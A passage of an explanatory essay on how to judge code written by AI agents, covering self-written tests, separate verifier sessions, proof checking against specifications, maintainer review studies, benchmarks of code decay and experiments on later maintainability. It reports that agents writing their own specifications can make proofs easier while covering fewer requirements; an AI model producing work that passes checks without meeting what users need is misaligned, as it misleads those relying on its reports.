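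Asking GPT-5.2 to write tests left its total at 359 solved tasks, because it gained 27 and lost 27. Telling Kimi not to write any reduced its total from 317 to 304 and halved the amount of text it processed. None of the four models' totals changed by a statistically significant amount, although Kimi's true loss could be as large as six percentage points. The agents could still run a project's existing tests or try out code without saving a test file, so the experiment doesn't show that they don't need to test their code.

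The contents of the files help explain the result. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five checks for each task it solved. The agents seem to use these files largely to see what a program does, which can help them write the code. But a printed value only works as a check if somebody looks at it and knows what it should have been.

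Passing an agent's own tests is also weak evidence that its code is right. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested ran tests while working on 97% of requests. Of the submissions made after a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Failing a model's tests can be equally weak evidence that code is wrong. When four models wrote test suites from a specification without seeing any code, the developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of those suites.

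Imperfect tests can still help guide an agent, even if passing them is a poor reason to accept its work. *REAgent* (2026), which uses generated tests to guide repairs, reports that many of the tests are wrong but that they substantially improve results. Mohsin and colleagues' search, which solved far more tasks than self-review, also relied on tests the agent had written.

### Tests by a separate verifier

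A second session can write the tests, so that they don't depend on what the code's author thought of. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested this with three small services, including one for booking rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from ten written requirements and tested its own work. All of its programs were correct. To find out how good the tests were, Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions.

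The builder's tests detected 85% of the faults on average, while tests written by a new session of the same model detected 95%. The new session wrote some tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the code. Its tests sometimes caught a fault that made the service recognise repeated payment requests only within one login session. The specification said the service should recognise a repeated request from the same user. The builder's program did this, but none of the builder's tests checked it, so they would still have passed if a later change had introduced the fault.

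The benefit was uneven. In one of the services, all the conditions that used Claude detected the same 14 of 15 faults. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected 85% of faults overall, no more than the builder's own tests did. With only one pair of models, this may reflect GPT-5.5's ability at the task rather than the effect of using another company's model.

The new session's tests worked badly as a condition for release, blocking a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Six of these blocks came from a mistake in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without their inputs. After the researchers fixed this, the tests still blocked a correct program in eight of the 15 runs, even though only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. When every test has to pass, one wrong test is enough to block a correct program. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all 100-test suites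 will contain at least one wrong test.

False alarms do less damage if they go back to an agent that can dispute them. In one run, the builder noticed that the failures came from the way the researchers' software called the tests, and left its program unchanged. No correct program became incorrect in any run. Cuadron and Gupta tested this more directly by randomly telling agents that correct work had failed. In about 98% of these cases, the work was still correct after the unnecessary repair. So a team can use an unreliable check to send work back, but should be more careful about using one to make the final decision.

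### What a proof checker settles

A test tries a program on particular inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so proof checking is the strongest case for the view that the reviewer's identity doesn't matter.

3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which the solver gets a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, and must decide whether some way of setting the variables to true or false satisfies them all. Suppose an AI produces a method for solving the puzzle and a proof that the method is always fast. If Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts the proof, nobody needs to ask whether the AI was careful or whether a reviewer followed every step.

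Somebody has to read the statement that Lean checked and confirm that it defines 3-SAT and running time as computer scientists do. The statement might, for example, count any arithmetic operation as one step, however long the numbers are. A machine that could do arithmetic this way could solve 3-SAT quickly, so the proof could be valid even if the method were too slow to be practical on a real computer.

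The same problem arises when an agent proves that its code is correct. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the work into three tasks: turning a request into a formal specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code does. A theorem prover can verify the second and third if the specification captures what the user wanted. Automatic checks on the specification can find errors of form, such as using a number where a list belongs, but they can't show that the specification matches the request.

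Sion and April express this with two conditions, taken from earlier work by Zave and Jackson. Let *R* be what the people who want the software require, *S* the written specification, *W* the assumptions about the world in which the program will run, and *P* the program. The symbol ⊨ means that whatever is on its left guarantees what is on its right. The software is right if

P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R

The first condition is that the program meets its specification, which a proof checker can settle. The second is that the specification, together with the assumptions, delivers what people need. Suppose the specification for the euro change requires every invoice to use the currency in the customer's record, and an agent proves that the program does this. If the old records of German customers still list dollars, their invoices will be wrong even though the proof is valid. The second condition fails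 because the assumption that the records are correct is false.

A specification can also be too weak. If it requires a sorting program only to produce a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An agent that writes its own specification can unintentionally make its proof easier this way. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) reports that one Kimi model produced equally many valid results from its own specifications and from reference specifications, so checking only whether the proofs passed would have shown no difference. But its own specifications covered far fewer of the requirements. When the researchers required both validity and coverage, the model's success rate was 34 percentage points lower with its own specifications.

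*Intent Formalization* (2026) calls checking specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. To make this easier, it suggests asking the user brief questions and using tests that stand in for the specification. At the invoicing company, an agent could show the sales director three sample invoices and ask whether they look right, so the director wouldn't have to read formal logic. A verifier that works from the specification can also point out questions the specification leaves open. Sion and April's verifiers raised at least one question in 91% of the runs in which they wrote tests before seeing the code. But none asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which was the researchers' own example of an open question.

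The person who answers such questions is still giving an opinion, but about a page of requirements or a few sample invoices instead of a thousand lines of code. This is an improvement when the requirement concerns what the program does. It doesn't help a reviewer choose between the five special cases and the single list of currencies, because a proof checker could accept both.

Computer scientists also have an advantage over the invoicing company, because they agreed long ago on what 3-SAT and running time mean. The company has only one line of English, written this morning, and nobody has yet asked the German customers where the comma should go.

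## Whether anyone can judge a design before its consequences appear

Choosing between the two ways of adding euros to the invoicing program means predicting which will be easier to change later. Researchers can't observe that in advance, but they can measure parts of the problem. They can ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge code that passes its tests. They can also have agents extend their own code, see whether it gets harder to work with, and check whether anything visible in the code beforehand predicted that.

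### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainer

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches written by AI agents (METR, 2026). The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The patches came from five models and addressed 95 real issues, and most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they would any contribution, without being told who had written them. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. They couldn't run the project's automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

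Maintainers also reject good work sometimes, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

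Not all of these rejections were about design. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests had missed it. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

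METR doesn't present this as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The human-written patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the maintainers were mostly judging small repairs, few of which could have taken a project in the wrong direction.

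### How far maintainers agree with one another

Someone with merge authority had approved each of the 47 human-written patches, but the current maintainers would have sent back about a third of them. An AI reviewer that perfectly reproduced the original decisions would therefore have disagreed with the current maintainers on about 15 patches.

This is only a rough measure of disagreement. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A project's standards can change over time, and the missing automated checks may have made the reviewers more cautious. METR also divided the scikit-learn patches between its two maintainers, so the study can't show how often two people disagree about the same patch on the same day.

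The disagreements were mostly about finishing touches. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human-written patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they may agree more about whether an approach is sound than their verdicts suggest.

### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a grade

One way to make such verdicts more consistent is to have maintainers write down their criteria before they see any solutions. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, did this at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into a list of checks. The checks take several forms:

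- Ordinary tests check that the change works and breaks nothing. A model first adapts some of them to the names and wording that the agent chose.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code.
- Limits on files and lines keep the agent from changing more than the task needs.
- A model reads the change and scores it against a written criterion, for example that it follows the project's preferred pattern.

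Adapting the tests matters because, as OpenAI points out, the tests in a pull request can be too strict. They were written to check one particular change, so another valid solution may fail them.

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking and gives it a weight. A solution that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so one that misses non-blocking criteria worth a fifth of the total weight scores 80%.

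To test the criteria, a task's author tries to pass with a deliberately lazy solution, then writes a valid solution of a different kind to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The author also writes four solutions meant to spread across the range from 0 to 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task.

One task shows how a maintainer's criterion can contain a forecast. The agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new helper function, which adds the word "warning" and prints to the standard error stream. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest straight to the stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, but under the maintainer's criteria this is a blocking fault, because the code is now correct only while the helper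 prints to that stream. If somebody later makes the helper write to a file, these warnings will be split between the file and the stream. Like a reviewer who insists on a single list of currencies, the maintainer is guarding against a change that may never come.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than FrontierCode 1.1. It puts more emphasis on requirements that an agent should infer for itself, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs, not only where the request mentions it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. The three had been within seven points of one another on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model.

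A score of 49% doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge 49% of the solutions. The share that clears every blocking criterion is probably higher, because those solutions can still lose points for smaller faults. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check the grades.

In 80% of Cognition's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged code. Some of the differences may come from adapting the tasks, but it seems that maintainers with 40 hours and an automated audit often want something better than what they or their colleagues accepted in ordinary review.

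FrontierCode measures how well an agent meets a maintainer's standards, but not whether code that meets them is easier to change two years later.

### Agents that have to live with their own designs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their earlier decisions. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. An agent writes a program from scratch for the first checkpoint of a problem, then extends its own code to meet new requirements at each later one. It starts each checkpoint without the previous conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the structure. It never sees the tests.

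One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that assumes Python throughout the first version has to rewrite much of the program twice. The first request doesn't mention other languages, so the agent is in much the same position as one that hasn't heard about Switzerland.

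Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each added "if". Every function *f* gets a mass:

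mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. Erosion rises if the agent adds its next special case to the large function, and falls to zero if the agent splits that function into simple pieces.

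Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, because the agent kept adding near-identical branches for each option instead of writing a shared helper.

The researchers also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub over their histories. Erosion rose in 53% of them, so some decay is normal, but the agents' code was about twice as eroded on average. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the agents' programs were small and new, and a checkpoint adds a whole feature, whereas a commit in a mature project may change only a few lines.

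Instructions about quality made a large difference. In one condition, the researchers gave agents a list of verbose and over-engineered patterns to avoid. The table shows the effect on GPT-5.5. It also shows later results for newer models, taken from *SlopCode Bench*, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for the benchmark. An agent passes a checkpoint only if its program meets all the requirements so far.

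| Code by | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 GitHub projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told which patterns to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |

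With the instructions, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average GitHub project, but the agent passed 18 checkpoints, compared with 29 without them. The list of patterns overlaps with what the benchmark counts, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the counted patterns without making the code easier to extend. In most cases, the code started cleaner but decayed at about the same rate as without the instructions. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the run. Nobody asked the agents to stop and clean up their code, which OpenAI's agents do regularly on the product they wrote.

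The problem persists in newer models. GPT-6 Astra writes much less redundant code than GPT-5.5, but its code is more eroded at both effort levels. Opus 5.5 and Astra both produced code that was less eroded at the higher effort level. A team that judged these models only by the share of checkpoints they pass would see almost no difference between them.

### A fault that a count would miss

An experienced developer can notice design problems that these measures don't detect. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026), who works at Thoughtworks, describes asking agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether automated builds of a project have succeeded. Doernenburg asked them to use the existing GitHub support as a model.

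CCMenu can contact a server with or without a token, a string that identifies the user. The existing code marks the token as optional, so the programming language, Swift, requires any code that uses it to handle a missing token. The agent's new functions wrongly required a token. When this caused an error, the agent proposed passing an empty string when there was no token. That worked, but an empty string now meant "no token", and all code that called these functions had to follow that convention. The right fix was to make the token optional in the new functions too, by adding one question mark to each function's declaration.

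The agents also suggested a cache that the program didn't need and copied the code for building web addresses into several places. Some of the copies left out a setting that developers use for testing. Doernenburg says the code worked in these cases but would have made the program worse, and that it took an experienced developer to notice. He found the newer of his two setups, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, good enough to use regularly.

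He calls this an anecdote, not a study, but it is still a clear case of someone judging a design when it was made, for reasons he could explain. Because he corrected the code, no one can know how much trouble the agent's version would have caused.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a 2025 study, compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with similar projects that adopted it later or not at all. It found that Cursor increased speed in the short term and complexity in the long term. The comparison projects probably contained some code from older AI tools, so the result shows the effect of adding Cursor to existing practice. The added complexity is a problem only if it makes later changes harder.

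### Whether the next change gets harder

Two experiments from 2026 tested this by giving an agent the same task twice, once building on code written by people and once on code written by an agent.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They discarded any rewrite that failed a test the original code had passed or that already solved the benchmark's task. The agent then tried to solve that task, starting from either its own rewrite or the developers' original code.

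In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was smallest for bug fixes, at about 4 points, and largest for refactoring (restructuring existing code), at about 8. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded on only one version of the code, and 64% of those successes were on the human version. If authorship made no difference, the split should be close to even.

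For *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes each from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each run with two different models, attempted the second and third changes both on the developers' code and on their own earlier work. The table shows how often they completed a change with all the earlier tests still passing.

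| The agent's own earlier code | Later changes | Completed on developers' code | Completed on own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Almost all of the disadvantage came from faults in the agents' earlier code. In one sequence, an agent's first change split some input into lines incorrectly. Its second change reused that code and failed, although the same agent completed the second change when it started from the developers' code. When the earlier work passed its tests, agents did as well on their own code as on the developers'. Cuadron and Gupta also found only a small difference on code that had passed its hidden tests.

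This suggests that correct code by agents is about as easy to extend as anyone else's. But Pan and colleagues' changes were small, with a median of 17 lines, and the median project had under 2,000 lines of Python. The agents' earlier code also tended to pass on easy tasks, as the developers' column shows, where structure may matter less. If we count only whether the new task was solved, the results still allow for a disadvantage of up to about 4 points for the agents' code.

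The two experiments seem to disagree, since Patel and colleagues also required the earlier code to pass its tests and still found a drop. One possible reason is that their tasks came from larger codebases. Another is that the existing tests didn't cover everything the next task relied on. Agents had sometimes changed how a function handled bad input, for example by returning nothing where the developers' version raised an error. The tests passed either way, but a later change might depend on the error. In that case the problem would be a defect the tests missed rather than the code's structure.

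Both experiments measured how hard the code was for other agents to extend. Neither tested this with people, and clutter that an agent ignores may slow a programmer down.

### What the code revealed in advance

A reviewer can act only on signs that are visible when the change arrives. Patel and colleagues checked whether standard measures of the agent's rewritten code, such as its length and complexity, helped to explain whether the human or the agent version led to success. They didn't. Three other things did:

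- The agent's first change had altered how the code handled input or errors. This made it 1.83 times as likely, in terms of odds, that only the human version led to success.
- The agent's second change was longer on the agent code than on the human code.
- Other models usually solved the task.

A reviewer can't use the last two, because they don't yet know what the second change will be. The first is also hard to use, because a model detected the altered behaviour by comparing the agent's version with the developers', and a reviewer of new code has no second version to compare. All the factors together explained only a small part of the outcomes. The researchers could trace about one in five of the failures they examined to altered handling of input or errors.

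Pan and colleagues tested six other properties, including the size of the earlier change, its complexity and how much other code depended on it, but none reliably predicted when an agent would do worse on its own code. Agents were more likely to do better on their own code if their earlier change had touched the functions the next task needed. But that depends on what the next task is, which was also the difficulty with the five special cases.

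These results weaken the case for using erosion to predict later problems. Orlanski and colleagues cite earlier research linking this kind of decay to slower and more expensive maintenance, and it may well have those effects over dozens of changes. But over one or two changes, a reviewer couldn't have used a complexity score to predict which code would cause trouble. A better test of a design is to have somebody use it. LibraryDesignBench, another benchmark that Snorkel AI lists, does this by measuring how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best pass rate, at 48.9%.

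### How to test a forecast

None of these experiments asked a person or a model to predict anything. METR's maintainers said whether they would merge a patch, but nobody then extended the accepted and rejected patches to see which caused more work. The same is true of FrontierCode. To find out who can judge a design early, researchers would have to collect predictions, wait for the consequences and compare the two.

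Pan and colleagues' method could be adapted for this:

1. Choose a point in a project's past and a change made there that allows two working designs, such as special cases or a single list.
2. Build both versions and confirm that they pass the same tests.
3. Ask each judge for the probability that the first design will make the project's later changes more expensive. The judges would include the agent that wrote the first design, a new session of the same model, a different model, engineers who know the project and engineers who don't.
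4. Make the changes that the project actually needed over the next two years on both versions, and record the failures, the time and the cost.

The project's history contains the later changes that the judges had to guess. Models might remember that history from their training, so the changes would have to be recent or come from private code. Some programmers should also implement the changes, since a design that is easy for agents to change may not be easy for a person.

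Researchers could score the predictions with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a senior engineer always names one design with 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The engineer's score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, only slightly better than always saying 50%. The engineer could be both useful and overconfident, and researchers couldn't tell either from a merge decision alone.

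The experiment would need about 200 pairs of designs to distinguish reliably between a reviewer who picks the design that needs less work later 60% of the time and one who guesses. It should also include a simple rule as a baseline, such as always choosing the shorter version, because a reviewer who can't beat that rule adds little to the choice between designs.

Half of the judges should also see the company's plans from the time. If agents predicted well with the plans and badly without them, their main problem would be missing facts, and teams could fix much of it by telling the agents more. If engineers who knew the project did better than agents even when both had the plans, that would be evidence of a skill the agents lack. If nobody did much better than chance, design review before a merge would be less useful than most programmers believe, and teams would do better to spend the time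 making designs easier to replace.

A company could start by having each agent or engineer who approves a change record how likely it is that someone will have to rework it within a year. The forecasts should stay sealed, because a team that reads a warning may fix the problem and make the forecast look wrong. After a year, the company could check whose forecasts were accurate, at least for the designs it chose to build.
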